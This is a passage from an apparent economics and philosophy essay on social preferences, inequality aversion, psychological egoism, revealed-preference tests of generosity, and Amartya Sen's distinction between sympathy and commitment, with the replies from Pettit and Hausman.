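where λ is how much a person cares about others' welfare and δ is how much of that concern goes to the person with least. They tested it with simple choices, some of which Fehr and Charness describe. In one, a student could leave herself and a stranger with 400 units each, or keep 400 and let the stranger have 750. Anyone with a positive α should choose the equal split, but 69% chose to give the stranger more. This choice cost them nothing, so a selfish person might have made it too. In another, half of the students gave up 25 units of their own to raise the stranger's payoff from 400 to 750, although this left them far behind. Neither selfishness nor a dislike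 of being behind would lead them to do that.

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel compared the motives more directly, with about 380 students of economics and business. Each student chose how to divide money among three people, while her own payment stayed the same. The students favoured larger totals and higher payments for the poorest person, and reducing inequality as such played no significant part in their choices. But the choice of participants seems to have affected the result. Fehr and Charness report a reply in which a majority of economics and business students again put the total ahead of equality, while most students of other subjects and junior bank employees put equality first.

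In Charness and Rabin's function, another person's gain never lowers utility, so the function cannot explain refusals or fines. Charness and Rabin therefore add reciprocity. In their experiments, people became less willing to sacrifice for others who were themselves unwilling to sacrifice, and they sometimes punished unfair behaviour.

Sally Blount separated intentions from outcomes in a 1995 study of the ultimatum game. Responders demanded significantly more when they knew that the proposer had chosen the offer than when they knew that a random device had. Yet some refused unequal offers even from the random device, when there was nobody to blame, so both intentions and outcomes seem to matter. Fehr and Schmidt reply that α can stand for resentment of bad intentions, since unequal offers usually reveal them. That makes the formula more flexible, but an α measured when people choose the offers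 may be wrong when the same payoffs arise by chance.

Models that describe intentions explicitly are harder to use. Matthew Rabin's pioneering 1993 model covers only two players who move at the same time. When economists apply it to a game in which one player moves first, it allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has cheated her. In experiments, second players almost never do this, though many cooperate when the first player has cooperated. Later models avoid this problem.

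Guilt aversion and image concerns make behaviour depend on beliefs, which experimenters find hard to measure independently of the behaviour. A dictator may give more because she thinks the recipient expects it, or she may assume he expects it because she was already planning to give. The evidence on being watched has also become less clear. Other researchers suggested that Hoffman, McCabe and Smith's secrecy procedure had made dictators doubt that the recipient existed. According to Fehr and Charness, further experiments found that hiding choices from the experimenter had only small, statistically insignificant effects. However, those experiments concerned being seen by the experimenter, while the Michigan experiment concerned being seen by neighbours.

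Inequality models also need a standard of what counts as fair. Fehr and Schmidt used equal payoffs because laboratory subjects start as strangers randomly assigned to roles. When people have earned the money together, their standard of fairness changes. Gerold Mikula had pairs of Austrian army recruits earn a joint payment and then let one of them divide it. Recruits who had done 62.5% of the work took 54.5% on average when they divided the money, and those who had done 37.5% took 42.7%. Both figures lie between equal shares and shares in proportion to work. A utility function that treats only equal shares as fair would leave out the weight that both groups gave to merit.

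### Why fair-minded people compete like selfish ones

Alvin Roth and colleagues changed the ultimatum game in 1991 by having nine proposers make offers to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. Competition drove the winning offer up to nearly the whole sum within about six rounds in each of four countries. Proposers in this game behaved as the self-interest model predicts, although ordinary ultimatum games in the same countries produced fairly equal splits.

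Fehr and Schmidt proved that their function predicts the same outcome whatever the players' values of α and β. Suppose there is $10 to divide and two proposers, one of whom has offered $6. If the other proposer offers less, she gets nothing, her rival gets $4 and the responder gets $6. She is behind them by a total of $10, so her utility is −5α. If she offers $6.10, she gets $3.90, which puts her $2.20 behind the responder and $3.90 ahead of her rival. Her utility is 3.90 − 1.10α − 1.95β, which is higher than −5α for any α and any β below 1. Her rival can make the same calculation, so the offers rise until almost nothing is left for the proposers.

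Competition between responders has the opposite effect. Fehr and Charness imagine two responders who would each refuse anything under 40% in an ordinary ultimatum game, and a proposer who offers 3%. If both accept, a random draw decides which of them gets the 3%. A responder who expects the other to accept cannot stop the proposer from keeping 97%. If she refused, she would only give up her own chance of the 3%, so she accepts.

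Werner Güth and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 1997 with five responders and 50 French francs. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. This was one small study, and offers were still falling when it ended. But the result fits the theory, in which a single responder who doesn't mind getting less than others is enough to make everyone else accept. If 30% of people don't mind, 83% of groups of five will include at least one such person.

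A responder who was sure that all the others would refuse might refuse too, because that would leave everyone with the same payoff. Her choice therefore depends on her beliefs about the others as much as on her preferences. Urs Fischbacher, Christina Fong and Ernst Fehr later found that such beliefs were a main reason for responders' behaviour under competition.

The same reasoning applies to public goods games without fines. In 12 sets of results that Fehr and Schmidt collected, covering 1,042 people, 73% contributed nothing in the final round. In their model, a player who loses 0.6 on each unit she contributes will contribute only if her β is at least 0.6 and she expects the others to contribute too. If she knows that one of the other three players will keep everything, contributing would put her further behind him, so the model predicts that nobody in the group will contribute. The 27%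 who still contributed something are more than the model predicts.

Experiments with employers and workers show that competition alone does not produce selfish behaviour. Several workers compete for one job, and the worker who gets it then decides how hard to work. A selfish worker would do the minimum, so a selfish employer would pay as little as possible. Instead, employers offer substantial wages, and better-paid workers make more effort. In Fehr and Schmidt's explanation, a worker whose high wage puts her ahead of the employer can narrow the gap by working harder, which gives employers a reason not to exploit the competition for jobs. A responder competing for a 3% offer, by contrast, can do nothing to make the outcome fairer.

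### How common each type is

Averages hide large differences between people. Rudolf Kerschbamer designed a test that sorts people into types by having them choose repeatedly between an equal and an unequal division of money. The unequal division puts the chooser ahead in some choices and behind in others, and the cost of choosing it varies. Selfish people care only about their own money. Altruists value the other person's gains even when behind, or at least never count them as a loss. Inequality-averse people value those gains when ahead and resent them when behind. Spiteful people dislike the other person's gains in at least one of these positions and never value them in the other.

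Fehr and Charness compare five student samples, from Austria, Germany and Poland, with four surveys of broader populations in Denmark, Germany and the United States.

| Type | Students | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Spiteful | 2–10% | 8–14% |

Students are much more likely than other people to be selfish, and much less likely to be inequality averse. Most of the early evidence against economic man came from students, so it probably understated how common social preferences are, and it may have slightly understated spite too.

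The mix of types also varies a good deal between countries. In Denmark 47% of people were altruistic and 23% inequality averse, but in Germany the figures were 13% and 65%. When researchers repeated the German survey two years later, the proportions were similar, at 12% and 68%. This suggests that the test measures something stable in the population, though individuals may have changed type.

Three other studies, one Danish and two Swiss, used an algorithm to group similar people without fixing the number of groups in advance. It found three groups each time. Inequality-averse people were the largest group, at 37% to 51%, followed by altruists at 30% to 34% and mainly selfish people at 15% to 33%. Spiteful people were too few and too varied to form a group of their own. In Denmark this method classed about a third of people as mainly selfish, while Kerschbamer's test classed a fifth as selfish,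 so the exact share depends on how researchers classify people.

The large gap between students and others does not appear in Nunnari and Pozzi's averages, where neither α nor β differs significantly between the two groups. One possible reason is that the types depend mainly on whether α and β are positive, negative or zero, rather than on their size, so two populations can have the same averages but very different mixes of types. Another is that 31 of the 42 studies they covered used only college students, which left few others for comparison. They also found that about 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, and that people's α and β were essentially uncorrelated. Someone who hates being behind may therefore be comfortable being ahead, so α and β have to be estimated separately.

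## Whether the broad model explains anything

A utility function can include another person's money, the gap between two incomes, the pleasure of giving or the opinion of the neighbours. This breadth raises two objections. One is that a person who acts on such a function is still only pleasing herself, so everyone is selfish. The other is that an economist can write a utility function to fit anything a person does, so the preference-satisfaction model can never be wrong and explains nothing.

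### Acting on one's own desires

Psychological egoism is the thesis that the ultimate aim of every human action is the agent's own good. It is broader than the self-interest model, which concerns only money and goods. An egoist can accept that the woman gave up a dollar for no material return and say she did it for the pleasure of seeing the cheat lose three. Egoists also accept that people want good things for others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* explains that they consider such desires instrumental, meaning that people have them as a means to benefit themselves.

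The thesis covers every ultimate desire, so a single exception refutes it, even if that desire isn't benevolent. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire was for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, which he might arrange in his will. Malice is a more common exception. Feinberg (1978) observes in *Psychological Egoism* that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others about as often as to help them.

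The simplest argument for egoism has three premises:

1. Whenever a person acts voluntarily, she acts on a desire of her own.
2. Someone who acts on her own desire is seeking her own satisfaction.
3. Someone who seeks her own satisfaction is acting selfishly.

Feinberg accepts that every voluntary act comes from the agent's own desires, but he calls this a tautology. A tautology cannot establish what those desires are for, so it cannot show that every voluntary act is selfish. Bishop Joseph Butler had already made the essential point in his sermons of 1726. If we call a desire "self-love" merely because it belongs to a self, he wrote, then no creature can act from anything else, but "this is not the language of mankind".

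The other two premises depend on an ambiguity in the word "satisfaction". Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, distinguishes the satisfaction of a desire, which happens when the thing desired comes about, from the satisfaction of a person, which is a feeling. A man may get the fame he wanted and find it empty, and people work for things they do not expect to live to see. If "satisfaction" means that the thing desired comes about, the second premise is correct but the third is not, because a desire to get a stranger safely across the road is satisfied when the stranger reaches the other side. If it means a pleasant feeling, the second premise assumes what the egoist had to prove.

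A similar problem arises with the word "desire". The philosopher Jan Lester holds that people always act to satisfy their strongest desire. Frederick (2013), in *Adversus Homo Economicus*, objects that a smoker may light a cigarette while believing that he would be better off without it, and may have begged his family to keep cigarettes away from him. Lester could answer that smoking must have been the smoker's strongest desire, because he smoked. But Frederick replies that if "desire" covers whatever a person aims at, the thesis is vacuous, because it means only that people aim at what they aim at.

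### Pleasure as an aim and as a by-product

People usually feel pleased when they get what they want, and some egoists infer that the pleasure is what people wanted. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal on every crossing even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

Butler went further and argued that pleasure usually depends on wanting something other than pleasure. A hungry person enjoys eating food more than swallowing a stone because she already has an appetite for food. Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was arguing in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when he saw some piglets drowning. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When his companion asked how the rescue was selfish, Lincoln said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the sow worrying about them. Feinberg replies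 that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs.

This reply proves less than Feinberg thinks. Someone who turns off a car alarm gets peace and quiet without caring about the car, and Lincoln may likewise have gotten relief from the squealing without caring about the piglets. Butler's argument does rule out a person who wants only satisfaction. Such a person wants her desires satisfied, but her only desire is for satisfaction, so she has nothing in particular to pursue. An egoist must therefore accept that people want particular things, such as the rescue of some piglets, and then show that they want to help others only as a means to their own benefit.

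Feinberg finds no logical mistake in the claim that people deceive themselves about their motives, but he thinks a claim about everyone needs a great deal of evidence. One supposed piece of evidence is that adults use reward and punishment to teach children to be kind. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children as young as 14 months spontaneously helped someone they believed was in need. Children that young are unlikely to have learned that helping brings rewards, although an egoist could suppose that they were born expecting it to.

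### Warm glow

Economists have their own version of Lincoln's explanation. In 1990, James Andreoni published a model of people who get a warm glow from giving, apart from any concern for the recipient. Let *m* be the money a giver keeps, *r* the money the recipient ends up with, and *g* the size of the gift. A giver who cares only about how much each of them has will rank outcomes by *m* and *r*, but one who also wants the glow will give weight to *g* too, much as a voter whose utility function includes a duty term values the act of voting.

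These two people can behave differently. Suppose each has $10 and plans to give $4 to someone who has nothing, but the experimenter first takes $2 from her and hands it to the recipient. The giver who cares only about *m* and *r* gives $2, which leaves her and the recipient with the amounts she had planned. The giver who also wants the glow gives more than $2, because the $2 the experimenter took was not her gift. An experiment can therefore refute the warm-glow claim, as long as the economist specifies it before seeing what people do.

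But a positive weight on *g* does not show that people give in order to feel good. A person who believes she has a duty to give, and takes no pleasure in it, would also put weight on her own gift. To separate concern for others from the hope of feeling better, researchers need to vary something other than money.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), the psychologist Daniel Batson asks whether we ever care about others "for their sakes and not simply for our own". His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that we do when we feel empathic concern, an emotion such as sympathy for someone in need. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) describes the resulting motive as having the ultimate goal of benefiting that person.

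In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 women at a university watch another student apparently receive electric shocks. Each woman could then offer to take the remaining shocks herself. The researchers varied how much empathy the women felt and whether those who refused would have to keep watching, giving four combinations. They used the same design in two experiments.

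In-Mind's *Altruism* explains how the design distinguishes between two goals. If a woman wants only to end her own discomfort at seeing the other student suffer, leaving works as well as helping and is much less painful, so she should help less often when she can easily leave. If she wants to end the other student's suffering, leaving doesn't achieve that, so an easy exit should not change how often she helps.

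In-Mind reports that in more than half a dozen experiments of this kind, people who felt little empathic concern helped less when escape was easy. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that among people who could leave quickly, those who felt empathy helped and those who felt distress did not. When people had to stay and watch, those who felt distress were more likely to help than those who felt empathy. Batson's hypothesis does not require this difference, which may be due to chance in experiments with so few people.

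These results count against the idea that empathic people help only to escape an unpleasant sight. They do not exclude Lincoln's explanation. His coach was carrying him away from the pigs, so he had an easy escape, but he expected the thought of them to bother him all day. A student who leaves the laboratory may likewise expect to feel guilty that evening. The design does not exclude warm glow either, because a student who leaves gives up the pleasure of having helped, however easy it is to leave. To explain the results in these ways, an egoist has to suppose that empathy increases the guilt or glow people expect, which is quite plausible. According to Hodgson, Batson designed his experiments to separate altruism from such ulterior motives, and found that self-serving explanations failed where people showed strong empathy.

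Robert Cialdini and colleagues offered a different egoist explanation in 1997. People feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so empathy may blur the line between self and other, in which case the helper is in a sense helping herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that nobody believes she exists in two bodies, and that people who were unsure where they ended and others began would also be confused in how they helped. The students who volunteered presumably knew who would feel the shocks.

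Batson's evidence makes universal egoism less likely without refuting it. Whether egoism is true matters less to economists. A student who takes shocks for a stranger gains no money or goods, so her choice contradicts the self-interest model whether she acts from sympathy or from fear of guilt. It fits the preference-satisfaction model in both cases, which is the kind of flexibility Hodgson complains about.

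### A function for any behaviour

Amartya Sen had a name for egoism that is true by stipulation. In *Rational fools*, he called it "definitional egoism": people count as maximising their own utility whatever they do, unless their choices are inconsistent. Hodgson thinks that even inconsistency would not count against the model. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can observe utility directly.
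2. Whatever a person chooses, an economist can suppose that the chosen option had some feature she valued enough to choose it.
3. Therefore no behaviour can show that a person failed to maximise utility.
4. An assumption that fits every possible behaviour says very little about why people behave as they do.

If an experiment finds that someone prefers an option worth $4 to one worth $5, an economist who assumes that people satisfy their preferences can say that this person enjoys losing or likes to see others win. The economist can also say that a diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may have changed his mind after a television report on mad cow disease. Hodgson quotes Samuelson's 1937 admission that "all types of observable behavior might conceivably result from such an assumption". He also cites Sen's charge that it is circular to explain behaviour by preferences when only that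 behaviour defines the preferences.

Hodgson adds that Gary Becker, who applied economic models to family life and crime, got his successful predictions from further assumptions about what people want, not from utility maximisation itself. Other economists have applied the same framework to rats and bacteria, which suggests to Hodgson that it contains nothing specific to human motives. People might conceivably not be maximising anything, so he does not call utility maximisation a tautology, and he allows that an untestable claim may still be a useful framework.

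His second premise is correct about any single choice. It is correct about a series of choices only if the economist may add new features after seeing each choice. The argument therefore succeeds against a model that leaves open what the options are, and its force against other versions depends on how much they specify in advance.

Hodgson also argues that utility maximisers cannot be altruists. In his view, an altruist accepts a possible loss of utility, even after counting any warm glow, and a utility maximiser never does. This argument treats utility as a benefit to the person, and so repeats the egoist's confusion about satisfaction. Suppose a woman's choices fit *u* = *m* + 2*r*, where *m* is her money and *r* is the recipient's. Giving away a dollar raises *u* by one, but only because she ranks the new outcome higher. She has a dollar less and may feel no better. Hodgson's objection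 does apply to economists who assume that people give only to feel good.

He also describes a parent who dives into a river to save a drowning child and finds reasons for it afterwards. This is a more serious problem for the broad model, because the parent may not have compared any options before acting.

### Describing preferences without explaining them

Gintis and Helbing (2015), in *Homo Socialis*, accept part of the charge. They write that the model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences", and they leave the explanation to psychology and evolutionary theory. They compare utility maximisation to predicting an expert billiards player's shots by solving differential equations. The predictions may be good even though the player solves no equations.

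This is a reasonable defence of a model that predicts something. The equations for billiards can be wrong because they specify where the ball will go. A model of choice, likewise, can be wrong only if it rules out some choices. Gintis and Helbing's model requires that preferences be transitive and that a person who prefers one option to another still prefer it whatever else is available.

Gintis and Helbing then describe a customer, Alice, who breaks the second rule. She prefers steak to fish unless the restaurant also serves lobster, in which case she prefers the fish because it is probably fresh. They make her choices consistent by treating "fish that is probably fresh" and "fish that may be old" as different dishes. Gintis had made the same allowance in general terms in 2005, when he wrote that preferences need only be consistent over the "appropriate" set of options. Hodgson's objection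 applies again if economists decide which set is appropriate after seeing the choices.

A fuller description is harmless when someone can test it separately. If Alice cares about freshness, a waiter in the restaurant without lobster should be able to change her order by telling her the fish arrived this morning. If she believes him and still orders steak, freshness was not the explanation. An economist who then proposes another difference between the two restaurants is no longer testing anything.

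As with Erna's manners, the test uses information about what Alice wants that her choices alone don't provide. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, attributes to Sen the general point that nobody can judge consistency without such information. So although Gintis and Helbing can leave the origin of preferences to psychologists, they still need some independent knowledge of what those preferences are about.

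### Counting contradictions in generosity

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports the most direct test of whether generosity is consistent. The researchers decided in advance to describe each option as two sums of money, one for the person choosing and one for an anonymous stranger. Each of 176 economics students made eight or eleven decisions about dividing tokens. A token might be worth three points if the student kept it and one point if the stranger received it, or the reverse, and each point was worth ten cents. The researchers paid out one of the decisions, chosen at random.

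Changing these values changes the price of giving. The table shows the average share of tokens that students gave away.

| Points the giver loses for each point the stranger gains | Tokens to divide | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 9% |
| 3 | 40 | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 21% |
| 1 | 60 | 24% |
| 1/2 | 60 | 32% |
| 1/3 | 40 | 32% |
| 1/4 | 40 | 37% |

On average, the students gave away more of their tokens when they had to give up fewer points for each point the stranger received, as shoppers buy more of something when its price falls. A student could still contradict herself. Suppose she has 40 tokens, each worth three points to her or one to the stranger, and she gives away 35. She ends up with 15 points and the stranger with 35. In another decision the values are reversed, and she gives away only 5, so she has 35 points and the stranger has 15.

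In her first decision, she could have had 36 points and left the stranger with 28, which is more for each of them than her second decision gave. In her second, she could have had 28 and left the stranger with 36, which is more for each than her first decision gave. If she prefers more for both to less for both, no consistent ranking of the possible combinations of payoffs can produce both choices.

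Andreoni and Miller used the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) and two stricter axioms to check for such contradictions. GARP extends the weak axiom to chains of choices. If a student chooses A when she could have had B, and B when she could have had C, she must not choose C when she could afford A with something to spare.

Of the 176 students, 18 violated at least one of the axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed any violation of GARP. Only three, or 1.7%, had violations that remained when the researchers allowed for an error of 5% of the budget. Among simulated students who chose at random, 78% violated the axioms with eight decisions and 95% with eleven. When the researchers instead created simulated students by mixing the real students' answers, the figures were 76% and 86%.

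Many people fail consistency tests of this kind once the researcher has fixed the options. Andreoni and Miller cite experiments by Reinhard Sippel in which subjects chose among eight goods, including Coca-Cola and video games, and 95% of them violated GARP. In a similar study by Aurelio Mattei, 30% to 50% did. These figures do not show that people are more consistent about giving than about shopping, because choosing among eight goods is harder than dividing money between two people.

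Hodgson could answer that Sippel's subjects may have grown tired of Coca-Cola during the session, and so maximised a changing utility function. That is possible, but accepting it means giving up the claim under test, that one stable ranking of the goods explains all their choices.

Consistent choices also don't show that a person is kind. Forty of Andreoni and Miller's students kept every token in every decision, so they could not contradict themselves. Another 25 always gave both people the same amount, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. In all, 43% of the students followed one of these three rules exactly, and the rest came close to one.

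In a further test, 34 of the students had a chance to be spiteful. The division of points was now fixed, and the student chose how much each point was worth, from nothing to ten cents. With 10 points for herself and 130 for the stranger, she could take $1 and let the stranger have $13, or lower the value to six cents, so that she got 60 cents and the stranger got $7.80. Eight students lowered the value at least once, mostly when the stranger was ahead, though only one lowered it to zero. All eight violated the usual assumption that more money for either person never makes an outcome worse. Only four of the eight made choices that fitted a weaker assumption called convexity, under which a compromise between two equally good outcomes is at least as good as either.

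### Predicting one game from another

A utility function that fits one set of choices is more convincing if it also predicts choices in a different game. Andreoni and Miller used their students' choices to estimate how common each type was and each type's utility function, and then predicted the average result of other researchers' experiments.

Andreoni and Miller's predictions were close for ordinary dictator games, but they left out two well-known studies in which the experimenter could not see who gave what. Dictators in those studies gave 9% and 15% of the money, while Andreoni and Miller's students gave 23% when giving a dollar cost them a dollar. The omission was reasonable, but it means the functions predict gifts only under a particular procedure.

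For public goods games, they treated a contribution as a gift whose price depends on how much the project returns. Their predictions roughly matched contributions in the first round and on average over all rounds, although results varied widely between studies. People contributed less than predicted in final rounds. They call this comparison only suggestive, partly because players in repeated games can learn or play strategically.

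They also looked at a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The functions implied that between 6% and 22% of choices would be cooperative. The range is wide because one large group of students would have been indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In an earlier experiment with 200 rounds and changing partners, 20% of choices were cooperative. The self-interest model predicts no cooperation among players who understand the game, so even 6% is closer to the observed rate.

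All of these are predictions about averages. They do not establish that a student who divides money equally in one game will cooperate in another, which one would need to know to predict that student's behaviour.

The same functions cannot explain why responders in the ultimatum game refuse low offers, because in them, as in Charness and Rabin's function without reciprocity, another person's gain never lowers utility. Fehr and Schmidt's function allows for refusals but does not transfer well either, since the average estimate of α is nearly three times as high in strategic games as in dictator games. Parameters seem to carry over best between games that involve the same kind of act, such as giving, and worst when people can respond to how someone has treated them. Andreoni and Miller concluded that later theories may have to include features of the game besides the final amounts of money.

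### What an economist has to fix in advance

These failures are possible because the functions specify what people care about. The philosopher Sterelny points out that rational actor models are empirically empty if a modeller may include anything among a person's values. The bare claim that people maximise some utility function is empty in this sense when the economist may redescribe the options at will, and Hodgson is right about it.

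The broad model becomes testable once the economist specifies what people are choosing between. Suppose only the two people's payoffs matter and a student's ranking of them stays the same throughout the session. If she gives a lot when giving is expensive and little when it is cheap, the model is false of her. Specifying the utility function adds further predictions. For example, a person who dislikes being behind should turn down a gain for someone who already has more than she does, even if it would cost her nothing. The test is strictest when the economist also estimates the function's parameters in one game and uses them to predict choices in another.

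An economist who assumes too few motives will sometimes mistake good manners for inconsistency, as with Erna and the last apple. Adding politeness as a motive is legitimate if it also predicts something new, for example that Erna will take the last apple when nobody else is in the room.

A version of the broad model that makes real predictions may still leave the motive open. A weight on *g* can predict how much a person will give after the experimenter has taken some of her money, without showing whether she gives for pleasure or out of duty. Hodgson thinks the difference matters for policy, and it can affect whether people keep giving. A charity that offers donors an easier way to feel good about themselves may lose the gifts of those who wanted the feeling, while those who believe they owe the money will continue to give.

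## Acting on commitment and norms

A donor who gives because she believes she owes the money may expect no pleasure from giving and no guilt from refusing. Amartya Sen thought economists had no good way to describe such a person. In *Rational fools* (1977), he distinguished two motives for acting on other people's behalf, sympathy and commitment.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sympathy means that other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare. If hearing about torture makes a man ill, he feels sympathy. If it leaves him no worse off, but he thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, he has a commitment. Under Sen's narrower definition, a person acts on commitment when she chooses something she expects to leave her with lower welfare than another available option, so harming herself by misjudging the consequences does not count.

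Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in one sense, because a person who takes pleasure in other people's pleasure can raise her own welfare by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, replies that her own welfare need not be her aim, because the pleasure may be only a by-product of helping. Sympathy need not lead to action, since a person may feel better on hearing that a doctor has cured a sick friend.

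Some choices serve a person's own welfare even though that is not why she makes them. Suppose she does her duty and would have felt terrible remorse if she hadn't. Sen's wider definition counts this as commitment if she would have made the same choice in at least one situation where it no longer best served her welfare, for example if a pill could have removed the remorse. Nobody can tell from watching her whether she would have, and she may not know herself.

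The woman who paid a dollar to fine the cheat could have had either motive. If his loss pleased her more than the dollar would have, she acted on antipathy, which Sen treated as negative sympathy. If she found the whole thing unpleasant but thought somebody ought to fine him, she acted on commitment.

Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains but admits he would have taken the small one himself, so the second asks him what he has lost. If the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one, he has lost nothing. His anger suggests he was thinking of a rule that whoever chooses should leave the better apple. *Sen's Apples* uses the story to explain how following a social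 norm can be a kind of commitment.

A more heroic example comes from Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, in which Richard Dudgeon is ready to hang in another man's place. The man's wife thinks Dudgeon is acting out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Dudgeon denies both and says only that he could not put another man's neck in the noose to save his own.

Sen accepted that commitment seldom matters when people shop for themselves, apart from occasional gestures such as boycotting South African avocados under apartheid. He thought it mattered a great deal for paying towards public goods, for voting, and for work that no supervisor can fully check. To show that it also matters for ordinary honesty, he imagined a stranger asking the way to the railway station. A local points him to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending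 to open the letter and look for anything valuable.

### Ranking the rankings

Sen complained that economists expect a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and her actual choices. He called someone who does not distinguish between these a "rational fool", with only "one all-purpose preference ordering". He proposed describing a person with several orderings of the same options, and then ranking those orderings.

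Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, describes three orderings that Sen considered for such a game:

- With selfish preferences, a player would rather defect whatever the other does.
- With assurance preferences, she would rather cooperate if the other cooperates, and defect if the other defects.
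- With other-regarding preferences, she would rather cooperate whatever the other does.

A moral code might rank the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the selfish ordering last. From this ranking we can tell that cooperation is right and also which of two imperfect people is closer to the ideal. People rank preferences for other reasons too, as when someone wishes she liked vegetarian food more.

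If two selfish players both act as if they had other-regarding preferences, each gets 3 instead of 1. Cudd takes this as a reason for them to act this way. But either player would get 5 by defecting while the other kept up the pretence, so the argument works only for a player who asks what both should do, rather than just what she should do herself.

Sen presented the ranking of rankings as a structure that could hold many theories rather than as a theory itself. A person's choices reveal at most the ordering she acts on, so an observer has to ask her about her other orderings.

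### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that people act on commitment has a weak and a strong form. The weak form says that some of a person's preferences are not about her own welfare, which contradicts only the self-interest model. The strong form says that some of her choices do not follow her own preferences or goals at all, even when those include the good of other people. This contradicts the preference-satisfaction model as well.

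Sen later separated three assumptions that economists had run together, which Cudd sets out.

| Assumption | What it means | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | A person's welfare depends only on what she consumes | News of torture makes her ill |
| Self-welfare goal | Her only goal is her own welfare | She wants torture to end and works for this at her own expense |
| Self-goal choice | She always chooses what best serves her own goals | She follows a rule, or serves someone else's goal, without making it her own |

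Violating the second assumption is enough for the weak claim, but the strong claim requires violating the third. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) makes the strong claim explicitly and argues that living in a society gives people reasons to consider goals other than their own.

Sen's best example is in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). An airline passenger is enjoying the sunshine from her window seat when her neighbour asks her to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game better. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but she lowers the blind. On Sen's account, she lets him pursue his goal without adopting it as her own, because she does not think it is her place to stop him.

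### Pettit, Hausman and what each side gives up

The philosopher Philip Pettit answered Sen in 2005. He accepted that people can change their goals after considering other people's, but denied that anyone can act on a goal that simply displaces her own. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. To act is to do something in order to achieve a goal.
2. A goal that moves a person to act is, in that sense, one of her goals.
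3. Therefore nobody can act on goals that are not her own.

Pettit could say that the passenger lowers the blind because she wants to be considerate. If the request moved her arm without her wanting anything, she would be more like a machine than an agent. Cudd puts this as a dilemma for Sen. If a commitment moves someone from outside, the resulting behavior is not her action, but if it moves her from inside, the commitment is one of her goals after all.

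The argument depends mostly on its second step, which, like the egoist's claim that people always act on their own desires, is true by definition if "goal" covers any rule a person obeys. Peter and Schmid (2005) report in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that Pettit thinks rational choice theory can accommodate commitment by distinguishing "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a person feels phenomenal desires, as she feels a craving, but need not feel non-phenomenal ones. This distinction saves the theory, but we could not detect a non-phenomenal desire apart from the reasons and actions it is supposed to explain.

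Sen's defenders have tried to resolve the dilemma. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that the strong claim makes sense for collective goals, where a person acts on *our* goal and not hers alone. Cudd suggests "tacit commitments", norms that people have absorbed and follow without thinking about them. Her example is Anil, who chooses a mango. He is pursuing his own goal if he wants to impress his girlfriend with his authentic Indian cooking, but if he chooses it because this is how people cook where he comes from, he is following a norm without any further aim. This is a believable account of habit, but it fits the strong claim better than it fits Sen's own examples, since Dudgeon and the passenger know exactly what they are doing.

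Elizabeth Anderson raised a different objection, that Sen never explained why it would be rational to act on goals one does not have. Sen replied that she had underestimated how broadly the idea of maximising could apply. Yet in 1986 he had written that reflective choice need not maximise any particular thing. Cudd, like Anderson, ultimately interprets him as rejecting the maximising framework for such cases.

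Daniel Hausman's reply depends on what "preference" means. Sen thought economists used the word both for what a person expects to be better for her and for what she chooses. Decancq explains in *Taking Preferences Seriously* that Hausman rejects both meanings. For Hausman, a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. It differs from a choice because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo prefers eloping with Juliet to dying, and he could have eloped with her, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead.

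On this definition, commitment is one influence on preferences. The passenger weighs the sunshine against her belief that she should not get in her neighbour's way and, all things considered, prefers to lower the blind. Her choice follows her preference, so the strong claim is false. Hausman can still accept all of the weak claim.

Hausman's account gives up the usual link between preference and welfare. Decancq cites Derek Parfit's example of someone who wants a sick stranger to recover. The recovery satisfies her preference, but it is hard to see how it makes her own life better, especially if she never hears of it. Hausman concludes that preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and only when those people are well informed and thinking of their own interests. He also accepts that "she preferred it" explains very little unless economists study how people form their preferences.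 Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, thinks economists do not need an explicit definition of preference.

Sen keeps motives distinct but gives up the convenience of a single ordering that predicts what a person will do. If he makes the strong claim, he must also explain why acting on commitment is rational. Much of this dispute is about words, since Sen, Pettit and Hausman could all agree that the passenger would have enjoyed the sunshine more, that she doesn't care about the game and that she will lower the blind.

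### Measuring norms

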